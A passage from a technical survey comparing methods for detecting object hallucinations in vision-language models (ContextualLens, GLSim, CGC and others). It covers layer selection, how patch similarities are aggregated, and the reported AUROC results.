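| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Reading text | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |

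The logit lens is close to chance on attributes, comparisons and relations, as expected, because its score only measures whether something is somewhere in the image. On questions about the environment it is well below chance, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. ContextualLens has the highest score in every category except counting, and its lead is largest on comparisons and attributes.

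The results on InternLM-XComposer2 are much less favourable. ContextualLens leads clearly only on comparisons, with 0.623 against 0.580 for the logit lens. On actions and attributes it is within 0.005 of the next best score, and on relations it ties with output probability at 0.755. Output probability does better on counting (0.946 against 0.885), the environment (0.835 against 0.811) and reading text (0.856 against 0.772). The evidence for preferring the contextual embedding to the logit lens is fairly good on both models, but the evidence for preferring it to output probability, which requires no extra computation, comes mostly from Qwen2-VL.

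The samples are also small. A chance level of 0.812 on attributes means that Qwen2-VL gave only 47 wrong answers among the 250, so differences of one or two hundredths are weak evidence that one score is better than another. ContextualLens also had the advantage of using labelled examples to choose its layers, which the other two scores did not. That probably explains little of the result on InternLM-XComposer2, because choosing the layers on the other six categories gave similar scores, but Phukan and colleagues report this check only for that model.

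HQH does not test the jacket argument directly either. Its attribute questions include wrong colours that belong to another object in the picture and others that appear nowhere in it, and the results don't separate the two. ContextualLens could do well on attributes mainly by catching colours that are absent from the picture. It could also do well because a wrong answer tends to have an unusual hidden state, as Du and colleagues' finding about low similarity to the text would suggest. A better test would use only wrong colours that belong to another object in the picture.

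### Why counting fails

When a model was asked how many people were in a picture, its answer "3" received a ContextualLens score of 0.891, and the answer "2" received 0.892. The best-matching patches were similar for both answers. A difference of 0.001 is too small to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

Phukan and colleagues explain that a patch's content has little in common with a number. A patch on a car may resemble "car", but there is no reason for it to resemble "two". The number is a property of the whole image, but the maximum keeps only the best-matching patch. The problem is worse if the answer's state also represents what the model is counting, as the jacket argument assumes, because "two people" and "three people" will then both match any patch that shows a person.

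ContextualLens still beats chance on counting, so its score contains some information about whether the number is right. Output probability does much better, probably because a model that can't tell whether there are two people or three splits its probability between the two numbers.

### Objects that are not there

For absent objects, context has less to contribute. The question is whether the thing appears anywhere in the image, and that is what Internal Confidence measures. Park and Li adapted ContextualLens to score single object words and compared it with Internal Confidence on the same captions:

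| AUROC, per cent | MSCOCO, Internal Confidence | MSCOCO, ContextualLens | Objects365, Internal Confidence | Objects365, ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.9 | 75.4 | 68.7 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 71.0 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 62.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 75.7 | 84.9 | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| Shikra | 69.1 | 69.5 | 64.4 | 59.6 |

Neither text vector is generally better for this task. ContextualLens is ahead on MSCOCO for all four models, though barely on Shikra, and behind on Objects365 for all but MiniGPT-4. It's not clear why. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on MSCOCO, ContextualLens does better on the two LLaVA models and Internal Confidence does better on the other four. Internal Confidence averages 76.2 per cent and ContextualLens 73.2, but ContextualLens is near chance on Gemma-4-E4B, and without that model the averages are 77.5 and 77.1.

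Internal Confidence and scores based on contextual embeddings seem to make different mistakes. Park and Li show cases in which Internal Confidence is very high for a hallucinated object because some unrelated region decodes to its name. Internal Confidence gives a word the same score wherever it appears in the caption, while a contextual embedding also reflects the text before it. Chen and colleagues found that deleting the sentences before an object changed its ContextualLens score but not its Internal Confidence. They also trained a classifier for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and adding Internal Confidence to the similarity and attention scores raised its AUPRC from 61 to 66 per cent.

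### Drawing a box around the evidence

The same similarities can show a user which part of the image an answer refers to. Phukan and colleagues do this in two ways, one of which produces a heat map. At each layer, this method compares the averaged answer state with each patch, taking both from that layer. It then scores each patch by its highest cosine similarity across all layers.

The other method produces a rectangle. At a single layer, it averages the patch states inside every possible rectangle on the grid and picks the rectangle whose average has the highest cosine similarity with the answer. LLaVA's 24 by 24 patch grid would have 90,000 rectangles to check. The method tends to favour a tight box because background patches pull the average away from the answer. It also removes the need to choose a threshold for each patch.

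They tested both on TextVQA-X, which has 3,620 questions about text in images, and VizWiz-G, which has 1,131 questions that people with visual impairments asked about their own photographs. In both datasets, people had marked the region that supports the answer. Precision and recall were calculated from image area instead of the number of objects. On both models and both datasets, the heat map gave better precision-recall curves than the same procedure with the logit lens. The boxes were often more precise than the heat map at any threshold, but they covered less of the region. Recall was higher on TextVQA-X, where the best box often enclosed all of the relevant text, than on VizWiz-G, where a small piece of an object can be enough to support an answer about its colour.

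Unlike Phukan and colleagues, Park and Li found that the logit lens located objects more accurately than cosine similarity. In their heat maps for LLaVA, cosine similarity found the objects but also gave high values to parts of the background. GLSim therefore uses the logit lens to choose the patches and the contextual embedding to score them. However, Park and Li were locating objects named by single words, while Phukan and colleagues were locating whole answers, many of them strings of text that the logit lens handles badly.

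A box can help a person check an answer, but it is not evidence that the answer is right, because the method returns the best rectangle even when nothing in the image supports the answer. In the example with four directions, a box that covers equal amounts of jacket and hair has an average embedding that combines green, jacket, brown and hair equally. Its cosine with "green hair" is 0.71, higher than the 0.5 for a patch on the jacket or hair alone. The method would therefore draw a box around both, and a user who saw green inside it might accept the wrong answer.

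## Which layers to compare

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so there are 1,024 ways to pair a layer for the word with a layer for the patches. There is no agreement on which pairs work best. Some similarity detectors use layers in the middle of the model, while others use layers very close to the output.

There are arguments against using either the first or the last layers. At the input, the vector for "sofa" is the same in every caption, so it contains no information about the image. The vector changes quickly after that. *LatentLens* reports that in language models that receive images through a newly trained connector, a text token's cosine similarity to its own input vector often falls below 0.4 by layer 4. Information from the image arrives over more layers. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced SVAR, found that in layers 5 to 26 of LLaVA, words for real objects attend strongly to the image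 patches. When they applied the logit lens to what attention adds at each layer, the correct word had a low probability in layers 5 to 18 and a higher one in layers 19 to 26. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) similarly finds that attention to the image dominates in layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, though by about the same amount for real and hallucinated words.

Layers near the output have to predict the next word. After the model writes "sofa", its last layer at that position might mostly represent "with" or a full stop, and such a state should match a patch of sofa poorly. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, suggest a similar reason why classifiers that detect hallucinations in text-only models work best on intermediate layers. By this reasoning, the best word layer should lie past the middle but well before the end, though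 the experiments only partly support this.

### One pair, a maximum or every layer

ContextualLens and GLSim use a fixed layer pair, with one layer for the word and one for the patches. A detector can also compare a word $o$ with the patches $p_j$ at every layer $l$ and keep the highest similarity:

$$s_{\text{max}} = \max_{l,\,j}\; \cos\big(h_l(o),\, h_l(p_j)\big)$$

Chen and colleagues define ContextualLens in this second way, always taking the word and patch embeddings from the same layer. Their results for it, including the near-chance one on Gemma-4-E4B, therefore don't measure how well the fixed pair of layers proposed by Phukan and colleagues works.

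Taking the maximum over layers avoids choosing a pair, but it treats cosines from different layers as comparable, and they aren't. Lee and colleagues found that in GLM-5.2 the average image token and the average text token are almost perpendicular at the input and become more similar with depth. If similarities rise this way, the maximum will nearly always come from a late layer. Suppose a real word's best match is 0.30 at layer 12 and 0.55 at layer 30, and a hallucinated word's is 0.20 and 0.56. Layer 12 ranks the two words correctly, but the maximum keeps only the values from layer 30 and ranks them in the wrong order. Standardizing the scores at each layer before taking the maximum would reduce the problem. Internal Confidence also takes a maximum over layers, but of probabilities, which at least have the same scale at every layer.

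Chen and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the choice of layers matters. They treat GLSim's layers as settings to choose, and it beats the maximum by 26 points of AUROC on Gemma-4-E4B and by 10 on InternVL2-8B. On Qwen3-VL-8B, however, the maximum scores 67.4 per cent and GLSim 64.7. GLSim also uses the last prompt token, so the layers can't account for the whole difference.

A detector can also keep one score per layer and use a trained classifier to weight them. Cross-modal Grounding Consistency (CGC), described below, does this.

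### The case for late layers

Phukan and colleagues argue for using middle layers because earlier work on text-only models found that hidden states there capture a word's context and represent concepts that span several tokens.

Park and Li measured GLSim's AUROC on MSCOCO for every combination of layers in four models. They used these settings, which they chose on a separate validation set:

| Model | Patch layer | Word layer |
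|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 38 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 32 | 30 |
| Shikra | 30 | 27 |

With the patch layer fixed at 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, performance improved with later word layers, peaked at layer 31 and dropped slightly at layer 32. The drop fits the idea that predicting the next word eventually interferes with the comparison, but it comes much later than one would expect from the argument for middle layers.

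Layer 32 is a surprising choice for the patches because the model's output doesn't depend on their vectors at that layer. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so a word's state at layer 32 draws on the patches' states at layer 31. Training doesn't act on the patches' final states either, since the loss is computed only on the words of the answer. These states probably resemble words because layer 32 applies the same transformation at every position, which turns hidden states into predictions of words.

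GLSim's design may also favour late layers. It selects patches by applying the logit lens at the same layer from which it takes the patch embeddings. Jiang and colleagues found that in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA, the words the logit lens returns for a patch have little to do with what the patch shows. A middle patch layer could therefore score poorly in the sweep because GLSim selects the wrong patches there, even if the embeddings of the right patches would match the word's embedding well.

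The sweep also evaluates GLSim's complete score. In both LLaVA models and Shikra, 60 per cent of the weight goes to the word's similarity to the last prompt token, which comes from the same layer as the patches. That token is text, so the layers that suit it may not be the best for comparing a word with an image.

### Cross-modal Grounding Consistency

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, compute a score at every layer. For a word $t$ at layer $n$, with hidden state $h_t^{(n)}$ and patch embeddings $v_p^{(n)}$, CGC is

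$$C_t^{(n)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{T}_t^{(n)}} \cos\big(h_t^{(n)},\, v_p^{(n)}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{T}_t^{(n)}$ is the set of the $k$ patches most similar to the word, by default 5 per cent of them. The word and the patches always come from the same layer. A model with $L$ layers gives $L$ scores per word, and these are the input to a classifier that learns from labelled examples.

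Nguyen and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B describe 4,000 MSCOCO images, and used 90 per cent of the images for training and the rest for testing. GPT-4o provided the labels. In one place they describe it as an extra check on CHAIR, but they say in their supplement that it replaced CHAIR, which they considered unreliable when words were ambiguous. They prompted GPT-4o to list objects that appear in the model's description but in neither the human captions nor the list of annotated objects. In the prompt's example, the answer is "meat", which CHAIR would ignore because it isn't one of MSCOCO's 80 classes. This method covers more objects, but it also counts real meat as hallucinated if the annotators and captioners left it out.

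The average CGC of real words was clearly higher than that of hallucinated words in early and middle layers, but the gap narrowed after about layer 25. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the influence of language on the deeper layers. They report an average of about 0.37 for real words and a range of 0.29 to 0.5 for hallucinated words. That range is probably a misprint, because it extends well above the average for real words. In one of their examples, the word "television" matches a compact cluster of patches on the television at layers 10, 17 and 22, while a hallucinated "table" matches no part of the image well.

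A linear classifier trained on the CGC scores reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.79 on LLaVA, 0.81 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.76 on InternVL2.5.

### Adding the spread of attention

Nguyen and colleagues combine CGC with a second measure, the Attention Dispersion Score (ADS), which is high when a word's attention is scattered over the image. At each layer, they average the attention from the word to each patch over all attention heads and keep the top 10 per cent of patches. They group neighbouring patches into blobs, counting diagonal neighbours, and discard very small blobs, since these are often attention sinks. Let $m$ be the total attention on the remaining blobs. They then rescale the attention on the other 90 per cent of patches so that it adds up to 1, which gives each of these patches a share $E(p)$, and compute the entropy of the shares:

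$$\hat{H} = \frac{-\sum_p E(p)\log E(p)}{\log N}, \qquad \text{ADS} = (1 - m)\,\hat{H}$$

$N$ is the number of patches in the image, which keeps $\hat{H}$ between 0 and 1. If $\hat{H}$ is 0.9, the score is 0.36 when the blobs hold 60 per cent of the attention and 0.81 when they hold 10 per cent.

The formula does not rescale the attention used to compute $m$, so a word that attends mostly to earlier text gets a high ADS even if the little attention it gives the image is compact. ADS therefore partly measures how much a word attends to the image, as SVAR does.

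CGC and ADS perform about equally well, and the combination does better than either:

| AUROC, per cent | CGC | ADS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84 | 86 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93 | 93 | 95 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 93 | 90 | 94 |

The gain on LLaVA is uncertain. In the comparison with other detectors, the best classifier using both measures reaches only 88 per cent on that model, while a detector from the paper that introduced Internal Confidence reaches 85 per cent. CGC alone is no better than this detector on LLaVA, although it is 4 points better on each of the other two models.

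CGC also adds little to attention features. When Nguyen and colleagues added it to a classifier based on SVAR, AUROC rose from 85.1 to 87.7 per cent on LLaVA, fell from 87.9 to 86.8 on Qwen2.5-VL and barely changed on InternVL2.5. These SVAR figures are hard to reconcile with their main comparison, where SVAR scores 75 per cent on LLaVA and 68 on Qwen2.5-VL. The test set has only 400 images, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

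They also tested the combined detector on LLaVA's answers to POPE's yes-or-no questions. The word "yes" names no object, so they computed CGC for the object word in the question. That word comes after the image, so its embedding can include information from the image. The combined detector's AUROC was 75 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the best other detector. The answers included only 217 hallucinations, so this lead is also weak evidence that the combined detector is better.

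### Testing groups of layers

To find out which layers matter, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier, a small neural network, on different groups of LLaVA's layers:

| Layers used | CGC, AUROC per cent | ADS, AUROC per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 6–12 | 76.5 | 72.4 |
| 13–18 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| 19–24 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| 25–33 | 75.4 | 64.6 |
| All | 84.4 | 85.8 |

The paper concludes that the middle layers, about 12 to 24, give the best results and that the last layers give poor ones. Its CGC results contradict this. Layers 19 to 24 are the worst group, while the last group comes within about a point of the best and has the highest F1 of the four, 74.3 against 73.3 for layers 6 to 12. Only the ADS results get worse with depth, and even there the earliest group does better than the middle ones.

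The last group has nine layers and the two in the middle have six each, so the last group's classifier has more scores to work with. But size alone can't explain the groups' ranking, because layers 13 to 18 beat layers 19 to 24 with the same number of scores. No group contains layers 1 to 5, so some of the advantage of using all layers could come from those. (LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so the numbering up to 33 probably counts the input vectors as a layer.)

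Nguyen and colleagues also support the middle layers with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to a classifier's predictions. The middle layers had the highest values in the classifier that used every layer. This is compatible with the table, because a score can be a poor detector alone and still be useful in combination with others, for example as a baseline to subtract. If a word is somewhat similar to every patch at every layer, a classifier that uses many layers can learn to correct for that.

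The last layers can do well even though the gap between the averages is smaller there, because AUROC depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the scores. If the scores of real and hallucinated words both follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, a gap of one standard deviation gives an AUROC of 76 per cent, whether the gap and the standard deviation are both 0.08 or both 0.02. A narrower gap would therefore not hurt detection if the spread of the scores shrank in proportion.

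### Why the findings differ

Results from GLSim and CGC both suggest that late layers work reasonably well. Park and Li also tried selecting patches by cosine similarity, as CGC does. Without the prompt token, this version of GLSim had an AUROC of 76.2 per cent on LLaVA-1.5-7B, close to the 75.4 per cent that CGC gets from its last nine layers. The two methods differ on early layers, which do as well as late ones in CGC but do worse in GLSim's sweep. The logit lens is the most likely reason, because it selects patches poorly at early layers and CGC doesn't use it.

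Supervision probably matters as well. GLSim ranks words by a single number, so its layer pair has to give good scores without correction. CGC's classifier can combine several mediocre scores and exploit any difference in them between real and hallucinated words, even one unrelated to the image. The difference in labels is a weaker explanation. GPT-4o and CHAIR disagree about which objects count, which could shift all the results up or down, but there is no obvious reason for this to favour early layers over late ones.

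The two methods may also use different hidden states. Park and Li take the state at the position of the object word. According to the supplement to *Beyond the Global Scores*, Nguyen and colleagues run the model on the text that precedes the word. If this is literally what they do, they use the state that predicts "sofa", whereas Park and Li use the state that predicts whatever comes after "sofa". At the last layer, the state that predicts "sofa" should match a patch of sofa better. That could help explain why CGC's last layers still do well, although it makes the narrowing gap harder to understand.

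Studies of related tasks don't settle which layers to compare either. *TruthLens* (2026) looks for the direction that best separates real from hallucinated object words at each layer, using only the words' own hidden states. The separation develops gradually and is clear at the last layer, so late word states contain the information needed to distinguish the two. *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement* (2026) reports that middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B are best for matching important words to the right regions of an image. Finding the right region and telling real objects from absent ones are different tasks and may well require different layers.

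The best layer also depends on the model. *HALP* (2026) trains classifiers at five depths to predict a hallucination before the model has written anything. Classifiers that used the last token of the question worked best at the final layer in Gemma3-12B and at the halfway point in Molmo-V1, with an AUROC of about 93.5 per cent in both cases. Classifiers that used the last image token mostly stayed between 65 and 70 per cent at every depth. HALP's classifiers don't compare word and patch embeddings, but if the same pattern holds for similarity scores, the choice of word layer matters more than the choice of patch layer.

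### Early patches and later words

CGC compares a word and a patch at the same layer. *LatentLens* gives a reason to doubt that this is always best. When Krojer and colleagues matched patches with stored words in context, they also recorded which of eight layers the best matches came from. In nine combinations of language model and image encoder, patches from the first layers mostly matched words from later ones. With OLMo-7B and the encoder SigLIP, most matches for patches at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and SigLIP, the matches came from layer 16, whichever layer the patches came from. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in six existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

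They attribute this leap to the processing that patches receive before they enter the language model, which gives them a form that words reach only after several layers. Text tokens quickly lose their resemblance to their input vectors, but patches often keep a cosine similarity above 0.8 to theirs through the middle layers. This held in the nine combinations, where the language model was frozen. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model was trained on images, the patches' similarity to their input vectors eventually fell to 0.10. The leap was also shorter in this model. Patches at the input matched words from layer 4, and patches at later layers mostly matched words from about the same layer.

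This suggests that a detector using early patches should pair them with words from a later layer, which might improve CGC's early scores. The argument against same-layer comparison is weaker from the middle layers onward, where patches in several models were closest to words from their own layer. This fits with GLSim's pairs being only one to three layers apart.

*LatentLens* also shows that patches in early layers have more content than the logit lens suggests. When patches were compared with words in context, more than half of those in LLaVA-1.5-7B had a fitting description, on average across its layers. Jiang and colleagues had used the logit lens, and took the unrelated words it returned in layers 5 to 18 as a sign that the model could not yet interpret the image. The content also appears early in training. In a model whose connector Krojer and colleagues trained from scratch, 67 per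 cent of patches in the first two layers had a fitting description after 1,000 of 12,000 training steps, compared with 17 per cent in the deeper layers.

The layer with the highest cosine similarity may not best separate real from hallucinated words. If the hidden states at a layer share a strong common direction, a word's hidden state can be close to every patch, whatever the patch shows. Krojer and colleagues looked for one form of this problem, rogue dimensions, and found no systematic evidence of it. As part of the analysis, they plotted the entries of the longest patch vector from each of the nine combinations. The entries were roughly normally distributed, so each vector was long because its entries were generally large, not because a few were extreme.

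This is reassuring about those nine vectors, but a plot of entries doesn't measure how much each dimension contributes to the cosine between a patch and a word, which Timkey and van Schijndel calculated. The plot also leaves out LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which Kang and colleagues found two extreme dimensions. A few stored words later turned out to be the nearest neighbours of most patches in three existing models, which is another reason for caution. Repeating the search for the Mid-Layer Leap after standardizing each dimension would show how much of the leap depends on such words.

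### Choosing layers without labels

Park and Li describe GLSim as training-free, and Phukan and colleagues use the same term for their method. The term is accurate in that neither method changes the model or trains a classifier, but both need labelled examples to choose the layers. Park and Li also use these examples to choose the number of patches and the weight of the prompt token. Chen and colleagues likewise searched for the best layers for SVAR and PAS in each model. Using one of these detectors on a new model therefore means collecting captions, labelling the hallucinated objects and repeating the search.

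A small set of labels may not be enough to choose the layers well. With 250 labelled objects, a fifth of them hallucinated, an AUROC of 80 per cent has a standard error of 3 to 4 points by the usual approximation. Comparing two layer pairs is easier than this suggests, because their errors come from the same objects and will be correlated. Still, the best of 1,024 pairs on such a sample could rank first partly by luck. GLSim's settings are a starting point, because the best patch layer was at or near the end in all four models. However, all four are older designs, and HALP found differences between models, so the pattern may not hold in others.

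Wang and colleagues propose choosing a layer without labels, using the intrinsic dimension of each layer's hidden states. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the states vary. They estimate it from the distances between each state and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first with probability $2^{-d}$, so if the two distances are usually almost equal, the dimension is high. Across layers, the estimate often has one peak in the middle of the model and another near the output. Wang and colleagues choose the first peak, skipping any peak after which the dimension soon resumes climbing. They choose it because they believe that it reflects meaning and that the later peak reflects the return of surface detail needed to predict the next token.

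In text-only models, this rule consistently picked the best layer or one close to it, and did better than the other criteria tested. But there it chose a single layer for a trained classifier, which still needed labels. A similarity detector also needs a layer for the patches. For the word, the first peak would probably be at a middle layer, and GLSim's sweep found worse results there than at layer 31.

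## From hundreds of patch scores to one confidence for a word

With the layers fixed, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives 576 cosine similarities for each word, one per patch. A detector has to turn them into a single grounding score. If $s_i$ is the word's similarity to patch $i$ and $N$ is the number of patches, the common choices are:

- the maximum, $\max_i s_i$, which ContextualLens uses
- the mean over all patches, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i$
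- the top-K mean, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in T} s_i$, where $T$ is the set of the $K$ patches that seem to match the word best
- a weighted mean, $\sum_i a_i s_i$, where the weights $a_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for patches that seem more relevant

Suppose a caption mentions a dog that is not in the picture and a bicycle that is. One stray patch has a similarity of 0.66 to "dog", and all other patches have similarities below 0.2. "Bicycle" matches three patches, at 0.62, 0.58 and 0.55, and its other similarities are also below 0.2. The maximum ranks the two words in the wrong order, with 0.66 for the dog and 0.62 for the bicycle. The top-3 mean ranks them correctly, because the bicycle scores 0.58 and the dog can't score more than (0.66 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.35.

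The mean over all 576 patches barely separates "dog" from "bicycle". If all the other similarities are 0.1, the mean is 0.1010 for "dog" and 0.1025 for "bicycle". A tiny shift in one word's similarity to all patches would reverse that order, and anisotropy makes such shifts likely. Nguyen and colleagues object to whole-image scores for a similar reason. A hallucinated word can be weakly related to many parts of an image, and together these can produce a higher score than a single strong match.

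Averaging over a few patches has a drawback too, because it can score small objects too low. Suppose a distant kite fills a single patch, with a similarity of 0.70 there and 0.15 elsewhere, while an absent object reaches 0.40 on three patches. The top-3 mean is 0.33 for the kite and 0.40 for the absent object, whereas the maximum ranks the kite higher. The image encoder may reduce this problem by spreading some information about the kite to neighbouring patches.

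### The maximum of pure noise

The maximum also depends on the number of patches. If nothing in the image matches a word and its 576 similarities are independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest will be, on average, about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to about 3.5 with 2,304 patches, which LLaVA's encoder would produce for an image twice as wide and twice as high, and falls to about 2.1 with 32 vectors, as in MiniGPT-4.

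Noise that raised every word's score by the same amount would not affect AUROC, but a real match has to stand out from the noise. With 576 patches, the highest-scoring patch for an absent object averages about three standard deviations above the background, so a patch that shows a real object and has an expected similarity of three standard deviations scores no higher on average. For an absent object, the mean of the 32 highest patch scores is only about 2.0 standard deviations above the background, and it varies about a quarter as much from word to word as the maximum does. The top-K mean therefore makes it easier to distinguish a real object from an absent one, provided the real object covers enough patches.

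Neighbouring patches in a real image often show the same thing, so patches are not independent and the maximum should grow more slowly than this. Still, in Park and Li's tests on MSCOCO, ContextualLens does best on models that compress the image into few vectors. Its AUROC is 84.9 per cent on MiniGPT-4 and 83.0 on InstructBLIP, compared with 75.4 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 70.1 on LLaVA-NeXT. These models differ in many other ways, so the number of patches may not be the reason.

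### GLSim step by step

GLSim uses a top-K mean, but it chooses the patches by a different measure from the one it averages. It also adds a comparison with the prompt. For an object word $o$, it works as follows:

1. Apply the logit lens to every patch at layer $l$ and record the probability of $o$.
2. Keep the $K$ patches with the highest probabilities. Call this set $T(o)$.
3. Average the cosine similarity between these patch embeddings and the word's contextual embedding at layer $l'$.
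4. Compute the cosine similarity between the same contextual embedding and the hidden state of the last prompt token, $h_l(\text{prompt})$.
5. Take a weighted sum of the two results.

$$s_{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in T(o)} \cos\big(h_l(i),\, h_{l'}(o)\big), \qquad s_{\text{scene}} = \cos\big(h_l(\text{prompt}),\, h_{l'}(o)\big)$$

$$s_{\text{GLSim}} = w\, s_{\text{scene}} + (1 - w)\, s_{\text{patch}}$$

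Park and Li call the two parts the local and global scores, but "patch term" and "scene term" describe them more directly. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they set $K = 32$ and $w = 0.6$, with both layers close to the output.

If a detector picks the 32 patches with the highest cosines and then averages those cosines, it favours patches whose similarity is high by chance, which produces the 2.0 standard deviations above. Picking the patches with a different measure avoids this inflation if that measure's errors are unrelated to those of the cosine. In GLSim the errors are probably related to some extent, because the logit lens and the cosine both use the same patch states.

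### The dining table and the handbag

Park and Li use two examples to explain why both terms are needed. In the birthday party example, a model reports a dining table. The scene term is high, presumably because parties with cakes often have one, but the patch term is low because even the patches that best match the word don't resemble it much. In the motorcycle picture, the leather seat looks enough like a handbag to raise the patch term for "handbag". The scene term is low because a handbag doesn't fit the scene.

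The sum handles both cases. In an example with invented numbers, the dining table has a scene term of 0.50 and a patch term of 0.10, and the handbag has 0.15 and 0.45. With $w = 0.6$, their GLSim scores are 0.34 and 0.27. A real cake with 0.45 on both terms scores 0.45, so a threshold of 0.4 would separate it from the two hallucinations, even though each hallucination scores at least as high as the cake on one term.

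The sum can't help when an absent object fits the scene and also resembles something in it. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows GLSim accepting a hallucinated spoon. The paper attributes the error to similar-looking parts of the image, and elsewhere mentions that spoons and knives are hard to tell apart because both are silver.

### What each part contributes

Park and Li tested many variants of GLSim on MSCOCO. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

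| Score | AUROC, per cent |
|---|---|
| Patch term, 32 patches chosen by logit lens | 78.8 |
| Patch term, 32 patches chosen by cosine | 76.2 |
| Patch term, 32 patches chosen by attention | 66.3 |
| Patch term, best patch by logit lens only | 76.5 |
| Patch term, weighted by logit-lens probability | 75.8 |
| Scene term, last prompt token | 79.3 |
| Scene term replaced by the mean over all patches | 71.3 |
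| Scene term replaced by the last image token | 65.9 |
| Patch and scene terms combined | 83.7 |

The two terms are about equally good alone, and combining them raises AUROC by more than 4 points over either. If their errors were independent and the scores normally distributed, the combined AUROC would be about 87 per cent. The actual figure of 83.7 per cent suggests that the terms share some of their errors, with a correlation of roughly 0.35 if the scores are normally distributed.

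Performance peaks at $w = 0.6$, but the scene term may not contribute 60 per cent of the result, because a term that hardly varies between words has little influence whatever its weight. The two terms may vary by different amounts, since one uses cosines between two text states and the other uses cosines between a text state and a patch.

Attention is a poor way to choose patches. Combining attention-selected patches with the scene term gives 79.4 per cent, almost the same as using the scene term alone. Attention sinks are a likely cause, and Park and Li's maps show high attention on irrelevant regions.

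How the patches are chosen seems to matter at least as much as how many are used. ContextualLens reaches 75.4 per cent with one patch, so going from one patch to 32 adds 0.8 points when patches are chosen by cosine similarity. The same change adds 2.3 points when they are chosen by the logit lens. On Shikra, the gains are 0.6 and 3.7 points. The cosine comparison is rougher because ContextualLens may use different layers, but the pattern fits the argument for separating patch selection from scoring.

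Weighting the patches by their logit-lens probability makes the result worse, probably because these probabilities are very uneven. If "horse" has a probability of 0.9 at one patch and a few hundredths at the others, the weighted mean is close to the score of that one patch. The results are consistent with this explanation, since the weighted mean scores 75.8 per cent on LLaVA and 73.0 on Shikra, close to the 76.5 and 73.1 for the best patch alone.

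For object names with several tokens, using the last token instead of the first lowers the AUROC from 83.7 to 83.3 per cent, and averaging over the tokens gives 83.4, so this choice matters little.

### How many patches to average

GLSim's AUROC on LLaVA rises as $K$ increases to 32, then falls. Park and Li attribute this to smaller sets missing part of the object and larger ones including irrelevant regions. Thirty-two patches cover 5.6 per cent of the image, about the area of a square a quarter as wide as the picture. The best value for Shikra is 16, and Park and Li use 4 for MiniGPT-4, or one eighth of its 32 vectors. Because objects vary in size, any fixed $K$ is a compromise between large ones, such as a bus, and small ones, such as a distant kite.

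Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of high-cosine patches that Cross-modal Grounding Consistency (CGC) averages at each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Share of patches | Number of patches | AUROC, per cent | F1, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 81.4 | 75.3 |
| 3% | 17 | 82.6 | 76.5 |
| 5% | 29 | 83.9 | 76.8 |
| 10% | 58 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| 20% | 115 | 81.8 | 73.0 |

AUROC is highest at 5 per cent, close to GLSim's best value, though F1 is highest at 10. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods use different layers and choose patches differently, but the differences are small for a test set of 400 images. CGC's classifier also appears to have used the attention measure ADS throughout, which would hide some of CGC's own sensitivity. With the default settings, the classifier scores 83.9 per cent here, while Nguyen and colleagues report 88 and 92 for the combination elsewhere,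 an unexplained difference larger than any in the table.

Averaging makes the most sense for patches, because the evidence for an object usually covers an area. Lai and colleagues instead use the logit lens to look for the object word in the hidden states of the prompt tokens. They found that taking the maximum over these tokens works slightly better than averaging the top few. A short prompt probably has only a few tokens that hold much information about a given object, so averaging adds uninformative ones.

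### Results on MSCOCO and Objects365

Park and Li compared GLSim with output probability, entropy, Internal Confidence, SVAR and ContextualLens. This table gives GLSim's AUROC and the highest among the other five:

| AUROC, per cent | MSCOCO, GLSim | MSCOCO, best other | Objects365, GLSim | Objects365, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.7 | 75.4 | 72.6 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.8 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 65.5 |
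| MiniGPT-4 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 74.8 | 71.0 |
| Shikra | 83.0 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 64.4 |

GLSim is ahead in all eight comparisons. Its AUPRC on LLaVA-1.5-7B is 94.2 per cent on MSCOCO, but real objects are the positive class there, and guessing scores 78 per cent. On Objects365, its AUPRC is 74.6 per cent and guessing scores 59 per cent.

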